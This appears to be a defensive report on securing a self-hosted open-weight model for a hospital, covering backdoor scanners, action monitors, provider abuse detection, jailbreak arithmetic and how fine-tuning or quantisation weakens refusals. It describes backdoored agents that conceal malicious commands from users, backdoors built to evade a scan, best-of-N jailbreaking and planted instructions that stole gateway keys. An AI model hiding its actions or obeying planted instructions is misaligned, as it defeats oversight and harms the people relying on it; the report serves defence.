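| Microsoft Research detector | 35 tampered, 31 clean | 91.4% | 9.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 tampered, 103 clean | 72.8% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 tampered, 103 clean | 56.1% | 1.9% |
| Neural Sentinel | 5 tampered, 17 clean | 80% | None as "backdoored", all as "suspicious" |
| Trigger in the Haystack | 41 tampered, 13 clean | 87.8% | None |

The tests are too small to measure false-positive rates precisely. The Microsoft Research detector raised 3 false alarms on 31 clean files, so its actual rate could be from about 3% to 25%. Trigger in the Haystack reports no false alarms on 13 clean files, but even that result is consistent with a rate of 20%.

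All of these scanners may do worse against methods they were not built for. The Microsoft Research detector was trained and tested on the same family of edits to the same three base models. Markovic describes a backdoor hidden in a memory component of some newer models, which that detector doesn't examine. When *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried the idea behind Trigger in the Haystack on another hidden behaviour, only one of 512 generated texts was related to it. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a scan that never runs the model. It identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors but in none of the 16 whose maker had anticipated the scan.

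### What a flag or a pass is worth

Suppose that one file in every 1,000 on a hub is tampered with. The true rate is unknown, so this is only an assumption. Out of 100,000 files, 100 are then tampered with and 99,900 are clean. The Microsoft Research detector flags about 91 of the tampered files and about 9,690 of the clean ones:

91 / (91 + 9,690) ≈ 0.9%

More than 99% of flagged files have therefore not been tampered with. Of the roughly 90,200 files that pass, about nine have been tampered with, so a pass lowers the chance of tampering from 0.1% to about 0.01%.

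A false alarm from the detector causes much less trouble than one from a probe on live traffic, because the hospital checks only a handful of files a year and can usually replace a flagged file by downloading another copy or going back to the signed original. But the hospital shouldn't treat a flag as enough evidence to accuse the publisher.

The chance of tampering after a scan also depends heavily on where the file came from. If the hospital puts the chance at one in ten before the scan, perhaps because an anonymous account uploaded the copy last week, a flag raises it to about 51%. A pass lowers it only to about 1%, which is still ten times the chance for an average file before any scan. This is another reason to check provenance first, since a scan can't make a dubious file as trustworthy as one with a good history.

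### Has someone removed the safety training?

Messenger's scanner looks for missing safety training instead of backdoors. It runs 16 pairs of prompts for each of three concepts. One prompt in a pair might ask for malware that steals personal data, and the other for code that organises personal files. As with a simple probe, subtracting the average activations for the harmless prompts from those for the harmful ones gives a direction. The scanner scores every prompt along that direction and calculates

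separation = (average harmful score − average harmless score) / typical spread within each group

If the averages are 9 and 1 and the spread is 2, the separation is (9 − 1) / 2 = 4. A model passes if its separation is above 3.5, gets a warning between 2 and 3.5, and fails below 2. The reasoning is that safety training pushes the two groups apart, and removing it often brings them closer together again. An optional second step compares the direction with that of a known clean copy, which can reveal changes that leave the groups well separated.

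Messenger tested the scanner on 14 models from four families, setting the thresholds for each model using the other 13. The scanner classified 10 of the 14 correctly (71%), compared with about seven expected from random guessing. Neither step can detect the kind of change made to one "uncensored" model, which complied with 97% of harmful requests despite having a healthy separation of 5.45 and an almost unchanged direction.

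The scanner also gave a failing result to Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, which is labeled as a standard instruction-tuned model but complied with 95% of harmful requests. The scanner measures whether safety training is present, so a deployer can't tell from the result who, if anyone, removed it or whether the model ever had much.

The scan takes 10 to 40 seconds. Messenger also put 20 harmful requests to each model, which took two or three minutes and identified the uncensored model that the scanner had missed. The hospital should start with the requests, then run the scan as a second check, because a dishonest publisher could train a model to refuse well-known test questions and comply with others. The same checks apply after a deployer fine-tunes a model, which can weaken its safety training by accident.

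### Limiting what a tampered model can do

Since every scanner misses some backdoors, the hospital also has to limit the damage a backdoor could do. The risk is greatest with agents, which can run programs, open files and send data. Zeng and colleagues advise companies to prevent agents from accessing credentials and sensitive files, log their commands and network connections, and require a person's approval before they do anything consequential.

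*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor that inspects each action before the agent carries it out. A small classifier rates the action, and if the rating is "critical", a language model checks the conversation to see whether the user's request justifies the action. On 10,007 actions, the monitor caught every malicious one and wrongly flagged 1.73% of the legitimate ones, compared with 16.35% for the classifier alone. The language model check ran on 43% of actions, and the average delay was about half a second.

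All the malicious actions were the same command in different conversations, so the perfect score shows only that the monitor catches one attack consistently. If an agent takes 20 actions per task and false alarms are independent, about three tasks in ten will have at least one false alarm. The monitor is still clearly better than reading the agent's own account of its work, because the backdoored agents almost never mentioned the malicious action to the user. Standard safety benchmarks didn't distinguish them from harmless models either.

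The discharge-letter assistant needs no tools. If the hospital blocks the assistant's server from reaching the internet and other patients' records, a hidden instruction to send data out can't succeed. A backdoor could still make the assistant write a wrong dose, which only checking the letter would catch.

### What a customer of a hosted model can check

A deployer can limit an agent's actions or test the model with harmful requests without having the weights, and the limits work equally well with a rented model. The other checks, such as comparing hashes, looking for abnormal neurons and measuring activations, require the weights, so a customer of a closed model has to trust the provider to run them.

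Zeng and colleagues warn that an employee with permission to change the weights could tamper with a model before the company deploys it, and they urge developers of closed models to guard against this. A large provider may well do that better than a hospital, where one administrator might control both the server and the logs. But the hospital can have a second person keep the hash and check the file against it. A customer of a managed host can scan its own download, but it also needs proof that the host is running the same files. A closed model's customer can ask who can change the weights and how the company would notice a change, but can't verify the answers.

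## What abuse detection is lost without a provider, and can it be replaced?

A model will still answer a dishonest employee or a thief with a stolen password, even if nobody has tampered with its weights. A provider that rents the model to the hospital watches for some of this misuse. If the hospital runs the model itself, it loses that monitoring and the provider's other defences, except for the refusals trained into the weights.

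### What runs behind a hosted model

The provider's first defence is usually a set of classifiers that check each prompt and answer. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an early set built by Anthropic. On 5,000 conversations from the company's chat service, the classifiers caused about 19 more refusals, an increase of 0.38 percentage points. They also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

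Providers have since reduced that computation by using activations. For *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Anthropic's researchers trained a linear probe on activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 and combined it with a small separate classifier. On exchanges about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the combination could be harder to fool than the small classifier alone, with a hundredth of the computation. The probe's errors and the classifier's errors were also more independent than those of two separate classifiers, which is a good reason to pair a probe with a text classifier.

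Google runs probes in the public versions of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues, who helped develop them, found that their best probes detected requests for help with cyberattacks about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro did when prompted to look for them, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

Customers of these services therefore benefit from probes without access to the model's activations, but the provider chooses what the probes detect. A hospital can't ask Google for a probe that detects invented doses, though it could at least try to build one if it hosted its own model.

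Providers also limit how fast each account can send requests, and compare payment details, network addresses and patterns of use to find accounts that belong to the same operator. Investigators then work out who is behind the activity and ban the accounts. Some cases start with a tip from outside the company. Anthropic's investigators found a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from a group that tracks the Russian mercenary company Wagner, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

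Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned more than 832 accounts for malicious cyber activity. That figure includes only the cases Anthropic had enough detail to analyse. Nobody can calculate from such counts what share of abuse a provider catches, because the amount it misses is unknown.

### Why many requests reveal more than one

Suppose one account in 100,000 belongs to an attacker, and attackers ask a certain kind of question about email servers three times as often as honest users do. After one such question, the chance that the account belongs to an attacker is still only about 0.003%. Each further question triples the odds, and after twelve they are

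3¹² / 99,999 ≈ 5.3 to 1

or a probability of about 84%. The calculation assumes that each question is independent evidence. An honest security researcher also asks many related questions, so real evidence builds up more slowly. But an attacker who spreads the twelve questions over twelve accounts keeps each of them at 0.003%, unless the provider can link the accounts.

Repeated attempts can also defeat a good filter. In "best-of-N" jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one gets through. If a filter blocks each variation independently with 99% probability, the chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. A system that judges each prompt separately misses this pattern, but tracking how often each account triggers the filter can reveal it.

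Anthropic's threat report, which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes a Chinese app studio that ran more than 20 dating apps. The studio advertised the people on its apps as real but used Claude to play most of them. In two weeks of April 2026, over 4,700 invented personas sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 users. The instructions to the model looked like those of an ordinary role-playing app, and neither the deception nor the charges for messages were visible in any single exchange.

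In another case, a French advertising agency ran about 70 news websites that appeared independent. They published at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, with political slants that varied by audience. Anthropic traced the sites to a single account through their shared hosting.

OpenAI also relies on links between accounts. Its *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two clusters of ChatGPT accounts, probably run from China, that the company banned. One wrote social media comments, posing as ordinary Americans, that blamed data centres for higher electricity prices. The other wrote comments and cartoons against US tariffs. OpenAI connected the second cluster to a wider network on X because accounts in the cluster and the network reposted each other and quoted the same post within hours. Most posts from both operations attracted little or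 no attention.

Even a large provider sees only part of a campaign. The dating-app studio used other companies' models to suggest replies and edit photographs, and Anthropic shared the details with those companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) also notes that an operator may use different models at different stages.

### The cases in which a deployer is the victim

Most of the operations in these reports used accounts that the operators had opened themselves, and the provider's monitoring mainly protected the public, so a hospital that gives it up doesn't expose itself to fake dating apps. Cases involving stolen credentials are different because the customer is also a victim.

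An API key identifies a customer to the provider, so a thief who finds one can send requests at the customer's expense and under the customer's name. Attackers linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys and deliberately mixed the requests with the rightful owners' own. Another group broke into an AI vendor's testing system, took its keys, and then tried the same method on about thirty AI companies in four days. A provider serving several of those companies could recognise the pattern, whereas each company could have seen only one strange intrusion.

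These cases also show that detection can be slow. Criminals had a hospital's key for three weeks. A determined operator can also return after a ban. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the operators of a platform that gave virologists in unsupported countries covert access to Claude, but they were back within days.

The report also contains a case that favours self-hosting. Anthropic says that Moonshot AI silently forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and presented the answers as Kimi's. Some of the requests contained live passwords and surveillance data. Anthropic competes with Moonshot and doesn't know whether Moonshot told its customers. If the account is right, those customers were wrong about which model they were using and who was receiving their data. An organisation running Kimi's weights on its own servers could not have been misled in this way.

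### Who hears about a detection?

Monitoring adds to the hospital's oversight only if the hospital learns the results. Under the usual arrangement, the provider's systems flag an exchange, its staff review it, and the provider decides what to do. Anthropic keeps flagged exchanges for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven, but the hospital may see only a refusal or a suspended account.

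Many hospitals and banks have negotiated zero data retention, under which the provider doesn't store their prompts or answers. Some monitoring still continues. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers for these customers so that it can enforce its usage policy. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), its automated checks also continue, but they judge each interaction separately, so the customer loses the search for patterns across interactions.

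Anthropic decided this was too little for its most capable models. Since 9 June 2026, it has required customers of Claude Fable 5 and similar models to accept 30 days of data retention, with an exception for some eligible organisations. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that espionage and extortion campaigns become visible only across many requests. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations, but approved reviewers can open flagged ones, and each access goes into a log they can't alter.

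Both companies have since designed systems that search for patterns without giving their staff access to the text:

| | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Where the text is stored | With the customer, or at OpenAI under the customer's encryption keys | In the customer's own cloud account, if it chooses |
| Who searches it | OpenAI's automated systems | Anthropic's automated systems, over a rolling window |
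| What the customer receives | Full alerts | The flags, for its own staff to review |
| What the provider's staff see | The type and severity of the risk | No review by Anthropic's staff required |
| Planned start | September 2026 | In phases from autumn 2026 |

These schemes would let a deployer use the provider's monitoring for its own oversight. The hospital would hold its own logs, as a self-hoster does, and also receive alerts from systems that have learned from other customers' attackers. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says the company consulted more than 100 organisations, including the largest American banks, and that many regulated customers wanted their own people to review the activity.

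The hospital would have to take the quality of the alerts on trust. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an analysis from August 2026, points out that neither company had disclosed its criteria for unsafe use or published an independent audit. It also notes that a provider's software must be able to read the text to scan it, even if no employee can. A self-hoster can avoid exposing its text to a provider.

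The alerts also cover a narrow range of problems. Anthropic lists attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and signs of stolen or leaked credentials. OpenAI adds an agent that continues after its user has told it to stop, which any deployer would want to know about. But suppose a nurse asks for a plain-language summary of the discharge letter of a neighbour who is on another ward. The request is identical to hundreds of legitimate ones. The provider doesn't know which patients the nurse is treating, and its policy on dangerous uses would hardly cover such a summary. Only the hospital can detect this, by comparing the patient's name with the nurse's assignments, and it can do so whether it rents the model or hosts it.

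### What a self-hoster can install instead

A self-hosting hospital can replace the provider's filter with a guard model, such as Meta's Llama Guard. Guardrail software, such as NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, runs a guard model and other checks in a fixed order and controls what happens when one fails.

Published scores only weakly predict how well a guard model will work on discharge letters. An F1 score, for example, combines missed cases and false alarms in one figure, but the hospital needs to know them separately. A letter from a psychiatric ward may describe an overdose in detail, and a guard model meant for public chatbots could easily flag it. The hospital still needs a slower model that reasons through each case to enforce its own rules, such as one against revealing an undisclosed diagnosis.

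The hospital can measure false alarms with letters it already has. If a guard model flags none of 300 ordinary letters, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 1%, which would mean ten wrongly blocked letters a day. The sample should include letters from the wards with the most alarming vocabulary. If the assistant also writes in Polish or Arabic, each language needs its own sample, because a filter that works well in English may miss the same request in another language. As with probes, recall is harder to measure because staff have to write the harmful requests themselves.

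The hospital has an easier job than the provider in one respect. Kramár and colleagues chose cyberattacks partly because malicious requests closely resemble the legitimate work of security researchers and programmers, which Google must not block. A discharge-letter assistant has no legitimate requests of that kind, so the hospital can reject anything that doesn't come from its own application or doesn't contain a letter. A thief who tries to write malware will fail at once. The hospital loses this advantage if it offers its staff a general-purpose chatbot.

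Identity checks and logs can replace much of the monitoring of accounts. Every request should carry the name of the logged-in employee, and the server should refuse connections from outside the hospital. A simple program can then count each person's requests and refusals. It might alert the security team after five refusals in an hour, which would stop a best-of-N attack long before its 300th attempt. It can also check the logs against the staff rota, so it doesn't need a classifier to flag an account that is busy at 3 a.m. when its owner is off duty.

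The hospital has to store prompts to look for patterns over time. Anthropic's 30-day retention period is a reasonable starting point, but the logs are then another set of patient records to protect. The software that manages access also needs protecting. Many organisations put a gateway, such as the open-source LiteLLM, in front of their models to handle keys, limits and logs. Anthropic reports that several attackers used planted instructions to extract keys from AI companies' LiteLLM installations.

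| What the provider does | What a self-hoster can use | What the self-hoster still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Filters each prompt and answer | A guard model tested on its own letters | Updates based on attacks against other customers |
| Runs probes on activations | Its own probes | Large numbers of real attacks to train on |
| Looks for patterns over time | Logs and counts for each employee | Patterns spread across several organisations |
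| Links accounts and checks identities | Staff logins, rotas and patient assignments | Knowledge of the same attacker's accounts elsewhere |
| Investigates and bans | Its security team and personnel procedures | Specialists who have seen similar cases |

The hospital can build better monitoring for misuse by its own staff than the provider offers, mostly from systems it already has. But without a provider, it is less able to detect outside attackers who have already practised on other targets.

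### Could self-hosters warn one another?

Providers publish some of what they know. Anthropic's report lists web domains, network addresses and other traces of several operations, and a self-hoster can add them to its firewall. But Anthropic publishes only its most notable cases, and the dating network it studied in April did not appear in a report until September. It warns other AI laboratories, authorities and directly affected companies sooner. A hospital running its own model is unlikely to receive these warnings unless it is already a victim.

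Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) accept that developers can't see how people use weights after release. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, published jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the model developer Zhipu, they suggest that developers gather information indirectly by studying abuse of comparable closed models, monitoring modified copies on public hubs, and taking part in shared systems for early warning and incident response. They say these measures could reveal some kinds of misuse but would not close the gap in visibility.

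The framework mentions the shared systems only briefly and doesn't specify who would run them, who would have to report, or how quickly a warning should reach a deployer. It does say that hosts and deployers need their own internal processes because the developer's controls "do not travel with the weights".

Studying abuse of closed models also depends on attackers continuing to use them. OpenAI notes that China's strategy for covert online operations emphasises locally deployed Chinese open-weight models, which no provider can monitor. As more attackers run models on their own servers, public threat reports will become a poorer guide to what attackers do.

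Deployers could start smaller, by sharing warnings through their industry bodies. Those for banks and hospitals already exchange warnings about ordinary cyberattacks, and one of the banking groups helped design Anthropic's new safeguards. If a hospital found an instruction hidden in a referral letter, it could circulate the wording, the date and the sender's domain without any patient data, and the other members could search their logs the same day.

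Hospitals that run the same open-weight model could also share their detectors. A linear probe for Qwen3-8B has 4,096 weights and one constant, and fits in a file of about 16 kilobytes. Because every unmodified copy of the model computes nearly the same activations, a probe trained at one hospital should work at another if their letters are similar and neither has fine-tuned the model. A small hospital could then use a probe trained on attacks it had never seen. The group would have to keep the file private, since an attacker who obtained it could rewrite a planted instruction until the probe no longer flagged it.

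## Who keeps a self-hosted model's safety training up to date?

When the hospital downloads an open-weight model, it gets the refusals that come from safety tuning, because they are in the weights, but it no longer has a provider that maintains them. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* warns that the protections on a developer's own service vanish once somebody runs the weights on other hardware. That is true of the filters around the model, but such warnings can give the impression that a self-hosted model has no safeguards at all.

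For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, downloaded Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers without adding filters. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past refusals. But it never refused on ten tasks that involved building a working attack on a piece of software and had no openly malicious purpose.

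### How a fix reaches the hospital

When someone publishes a new jailbreak, a provider can block the wording in its filter, change the model's standing instructions, and later train a version that resists it. Every customer gets these fixes automatically.

A self-hosting hospital has to find out about the jailbreak and try it on its own copy, because a fine-tuned or compressed copy may react differently from the original. If the jailbreak works, the hospital needs new weights, from the developer or from its own training. It then has to rerun its tests, recheck its probes and alert thresholds, and replace the model on its servers while keeping the old one in case something breaks. In the meantime, it can block the jailbreak's wording in its own filter as quickly as a provider could.

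The inference engine also needs patches, but these are ordinary software updates. When developers fix a security flaw in an engine such as vLLM, they release a new version, and the hospital's IT department can look up which of its machines run an older one. The update doesn't change the weights, so a sample of the regression tests will usually show whether the answers have changed. The hospital can also pay for help, such as the packaged software for running open models that NVIDIA sells as part of an enterprise licence.

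A developer can't fix a model with a small patch, because it can't identify the few faulty numbers among billions. Instead, it trains the model further and publishes new weights. The new version may answer any prompt differently, including those that worked well before. A hospital that installs only engine updates will have a secure server running a model with the same weaknesses it had when it was downloaded.

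### Do developers publish safety fixes?

Even a hospital that installs every new model may not get the fix it needs. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro for the safety organisation FAR.AI. The model refused every direct harmful request, but a jailbreak circulated on social media for an earlier model, V3.2, worked every time without any changes. They used DeepSeek's own API, so the company's service wasn't blocking the jailbreak either.

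Developers also differ in how much they test before release. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel write in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in 2025 for further safety tests, which included fine-tuning it to perform malicious tasks. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations. CAISI notes that Zhipu reported no results of its own for GLM-5.2's safeguards or its resistance to planted instructions. Without such results, a hospital has to run its own tests to tell whether a new release is an improvement.

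Nobody seems to have measured how long self-hosters keep a model before replacing it. Download counts don't show which old copies are still in use. Developers of open-weight models also don't appear to share a channel for safety advisories like the one that exists for software flaws, so the hospital will probably have to follow research papers and social media, or pay a supplier to do so.

### How fine-tuning weakens refusals

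The hospital can also weaken the safety tuning by accident. Markovic reports warnings from Microsoft and NVIDIA that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can reduce its protections without changing its performance on tasks.

Researchers have known this about fine-tuning since 2023, when Qi and colleagues published *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* The explanation starts with what fine-tuning rewards. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) gives the usual objective, which training tries to make as small as possible:

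L = −average of log p(y | x)

Here x could be a discharge letter, y the simplified version the hospital wants, and p(y | x) the probability the model assigns to that version. If none of the examples contains a refusal, L does not penalise the model for losing the ability to refuse.

The model may still recognise a harmful request after fine-tuning. *When Safety Routing Breaks* argues that fine-tuning damages the mechanism that turns this recognition into a refusal, which would also explain why refusals can often be restored. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) found the same pattern in models that process speech.

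A hospital could easily choose training examples that make the problem worse. If its assistant refuses to simplify psychiatric letters that mention overdoses, the obvious remedy is to fine-tune it on such letters paired with good answers. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) examines when training a model to answer harmless requests it used to refuse also leads it to answer harmful ones.

General safety tests can miss the damage done by fine-tuning. *SafeTune* (2026) describes a model fine-tuned on 1,035 loan decisions. Its refusal rate on general tests fell by only four points, but when the researchers tried to make it break fair-lending rules, it never refused, and 96% of its responses justified decisions by characteristics such as sex or religion. They partly repaired it with gentle steering in an early layer, which increased refusals without lowering the quality of its decisions. A self-hoster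 can make the same repair, but only if it has written tests that reveal the fault. The hospital, for example, might test whether its model refuses to leave a medication error out of a letter.

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety tuning even when the examples don't concern a sensitive subject. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B lost a substantial part of their safety tuning after training on school mathematics problems, though less than after training on harmful examples. Medical training doesn't reliably make a model safer either, so a hospital shouldn't assume a model is cautious because its name includes the word "medical". *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found no significant overall safety benefit from medical training. UltraMedical became consistently safer, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe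 became less safe.

Customers of closed models face the same problem if their provider sells fine-tuning. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that fine-tuning could make OpenAI's GPT-4o mini produce more toxic answers. The researchers also fine-tuned models five times in nearly the same way and compared how harmful the copies were, since chance alone can make them differ. The hospital should therefore test the exact copy it plans to use. It should also check that the answers still make sense, because a model that produces nonsense may look harmless. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) argues for judging safety and capability together.

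Organisations that download someone else's fine-tune inherit any damage it did to the model's safety training. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) counted about 2,700 public derivatives of four small models and warns that organisations may reuse such models without repeating the safety tuning. It proposes a patch that needs no further training. A model merged with a less cautious one may also take on some of that model's behaviour.

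### What compression does to refusals

Quantisation has less predictable effects. Its rounding errors can make a model refuse less, refuse more or behave as before.

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared three small models with their compressed copies. On 400 jailbreak prompts, Llama 3.2 3B complied with 45.0% at full precision and 34.8% at four bits. Each prompt went to both versions, so the ones on which they differed are the most informative. The original complied and the copy didn't on 54 prompts, and the reverse happened on 13:

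(54 − 13) / 400 ≈ 10.3 percentage points

If compression had made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur less than once in a million tries. But the copy also refused more harmless requests that resembled jailbreaks, so it hadn't become better at recognising harm.

Qwen2.5-3B changed in the opposite direction on a different test, in which Kaya prefilled its reply with the first eight tokens of a compliant answer. According to an AI judge, the model went on to produce harmful content for 18.0% of requests at full precision and 24.2% at four bits. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change on either test.

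To find out why, Kaya added random errors of the same size as the rounding errors to the weights, and their average effect was close to zero. Reversing the sign of the real rounding errors reversed their effect, so the pattern of errors mattered more than their size. A deployer therefore can't predict the result from the number of bits. One popular four-bit format, Q4_K_M, changed neither Llama 3.2 3B nor Qwen2.5-3B. An earlier audit that Kaya cites found changes of up to 57 points with some other formats but at most 3 with Q4_K_M.

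The hospital should run the same few hundred prompts through the original and the compressed copy and compare the overall refusal rates. It shouldn't worry about every changed answer, because even compression to eight bits changed between 3% and 10% of the individual verdicts while leaving the overall rates almost unchanged.

### Comparing bare models with whole services

Tests that compare open-weight and closed models often include safety filters only for the closed ones. In its safeguard tests, CAISI ran GPT-5.5 and several Claude models as the public gets them, with filters on, but ran GLM-5.2 without any. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, though less often than other Chinese ones. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that similarly tests closed models through their makers' services and open-weight models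 locally, without safety classifiers.

This is a fair test of what a hospital gets if it downloads a model and adds nothing. It doesn't show which developer has the better safety tuning, because the closed models' filters may have stopped some of the requests. It also doesn't show how a self-hosted model would perform behind a good guard model, which the hospital can find out only by testing its whole system.

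Other comparisons are made with the filters off. In July 2026, British and American evaluators published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. According to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, the evaluators disabled the American models' system-level safeguards to see what those models could do. They also found that Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive operations. Because the closed services were running without their usual protections, this is evidence of a weakness in Kimi K3 but not of how much worse it is than a closed service.

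Results vary widely within each group too. NIST (2025), the agency that houses CAISI, found that DeepSeek's most secure model at the time answered 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American reference models. GLM-5.2's resistance to public jailbreaks ten months later suggests that Chinese open-weight models need not be that weak, although the tests were different. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that, among closed models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood FAR.AI's attacks, but FAR.AI broke the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. *Guardrails Under Test*, a pilot study of 23 open-weight and four closed models, ranked Claude and the open-weight Falcon3 as the safest and concluded that being open or closed is not what separates safer models from less safe ones.

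Most of these tests involve users who want help with weapons or cyberattacks, and a discharge-letter assistant will rarely get such requests. CAISI ran a test closer to the hospital's problem, in which it hid instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents and checked whether the model followed them. None of 31 public attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. When an automated system searched for new attacks, GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed ones. A hospital choosing a model should give this result more weight than the biology scores.

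### Retraining a model for the deployer's own risks

A provider trains its model for millions of customers, so it may never fix a fault that matters to only one hospital, but a hospital that hosts its own model can try to fix it. Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (1 December 2026) describes how the company retrained two of NVIDIA's open-weight models to handle particular risks. Each test paired requests the model should refuse with similar ones it should answer.

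| Model and risk | Before | After | Effect on legitimate use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning: risk score on dangerous requests, often disguised (lower is better) | 25.8 | 15.3 | Over-refusal score on harmless look-alikes rose from 8.0% to 12.5% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Bolt: requests to profile people that it declined | 8% | 59% | Completed 99.8% of the lawful versions, as before |
| Nemotron 3.5 Bolt: planted instructions to waste tokens that it ignored | 47% | 93% | No loss of capability |

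Lightning's scores come from runs where it reasoned before answering. Without reasoning, its risk score was much worse, at 56.4 before the training and 38.1 after. With reasoning, the first stage of training reduced the score from 25.8 to 20.8 without adding refusals, so the extra refusals came from the later stages. A deployer that cared more about usefulness could stop after the first stage.

The profiling result is the best argument for retraining. Bolt learned to decline requests such as flagging which job candidates were probably born abroad, but continued to rank candidates by interview score. It also declined 54% of profiling requests in two areas absent from the training data, tenant screening and enforcement. The training took 27 GPU-hours and cost about $186 in computing. But Bolt still went along with 41% of the profiling requests, so an employer would need another check.

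Scale has a commercial interest in these results. It is NVIDIA's partner in this work and built the profiling test and the FORTRESS benchmark that produced Lightning's risk scores. Its specialists also wrote much of Lightning's training data. The $186 doesn't include their time, which would probably be the larger expense for a hospital.

The hospital could use the same design to stop its assistant from inventing doses. Its staff would collect letters that lack a dose, where the assistant should point out the gap, and matching letters that contain one, where it should copy the dose correctly. They would train the assistant on half of each set and test it on the other half. The hospital would then have to rerun its other safety tests, because this is also fine-tuning and could weaken unrelated refusals.

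The deployer should first try a simpler change, which is to have the model reason before it answers. Scale found that Lightning pointed out a missing fact 86% of the time when it reasoned first, but only 37% of the time when it didn't. A hospital that had turned reasoning off to save money could therefore improve its model's performance a lot by turning it back on. Some closed services also allow this.

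### Depending on the next release

The hospital can repair some faults itself, but it is unlikely to train a successor to Kimi K3. It depends on a developer for a better model. That developer has no contract with the hospital and may stop publishing weights at any time.

Many of those developers are Chinese. *The Model You Downloaded* (siliconsandstudio) reports that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from Hugging Face over a year, compared with 36.5% for American ones. In October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models. AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) that the draft would exempt technology already public through open-source releases and simplify licensing for open-source exports.

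The hospital could therefore keep using the weights it has. But a government can delay or refuse even a simplified licence. It is also unclear whether a developer would need a new licence to publish a safety fix for an old model. Because the draft doesn't cover access through websites and APIs, the extra work of getting a licence might lead some companies to release updates only through their own services.

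A customer of a closed model depends on its provider even more, because the provider can withdraw the model. The self-hoster's model will keep running, but published jailbreaks for it will accumulate and its refusals won't improve. The hospital can prepare by keeping its test letters, harmful requests and training examples in a form that works with any model. If the model's developer stops publishing, the hospital can then run the same tests on another company's weights and repeat the retraining.

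## What do deployers do with the access they have?

A hospital makes good use of its access if it archives its old models, tests every compressed copy and keeps a set of harmful requests ready for testing the next release. Real self-hosters include hobbyists running a model on a home computer, ordinary companies and agencies, and organisations that employ machine-learning specialists. These groups differ so much that readers can infer little about one from a figure for another. Many of the published figures cover servers that their owners have left open to the internet, because researchers can count those without asking anyone.

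### Servers left open to the internet

Hobbyists and small teams often run open-weight models with Ollama, an inference engine that needs little setup. By default, it accepts connections only from the machine it runs on. Owners can change one setting to use it from another device, but anyone on the internet can then send it prompts unless something else blocks the traffic.

SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, describes a census of such servers in *Silent Brothers*. It worked with Censys, which scans the internet for exposed systems, and together they recorded 175,108 Ollama hosts in 130 countries over 293 days. Many soon disappeared, and 36% turned up only once. About 23,000 hosts, or 13%, turned up more than 100 times each and accounted for nearly 76% of the 7.23 million observations. That total is about 24,700 observations a day, so the scans found at most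 that many hosts on an average day.

More than 48% of the hosts advertised tool use, which lets a model run code or contact other software. SentinelLABS considers this the most serious risk in the census, because a stranger's prompt to an open server could set off real actions. But the figure covers what the models support, so it doesn't show how many owners had connected tools. Only 26% of hosts had a model designed to reason at length before answering, so most owners probably had no separate reasoning trace to read.

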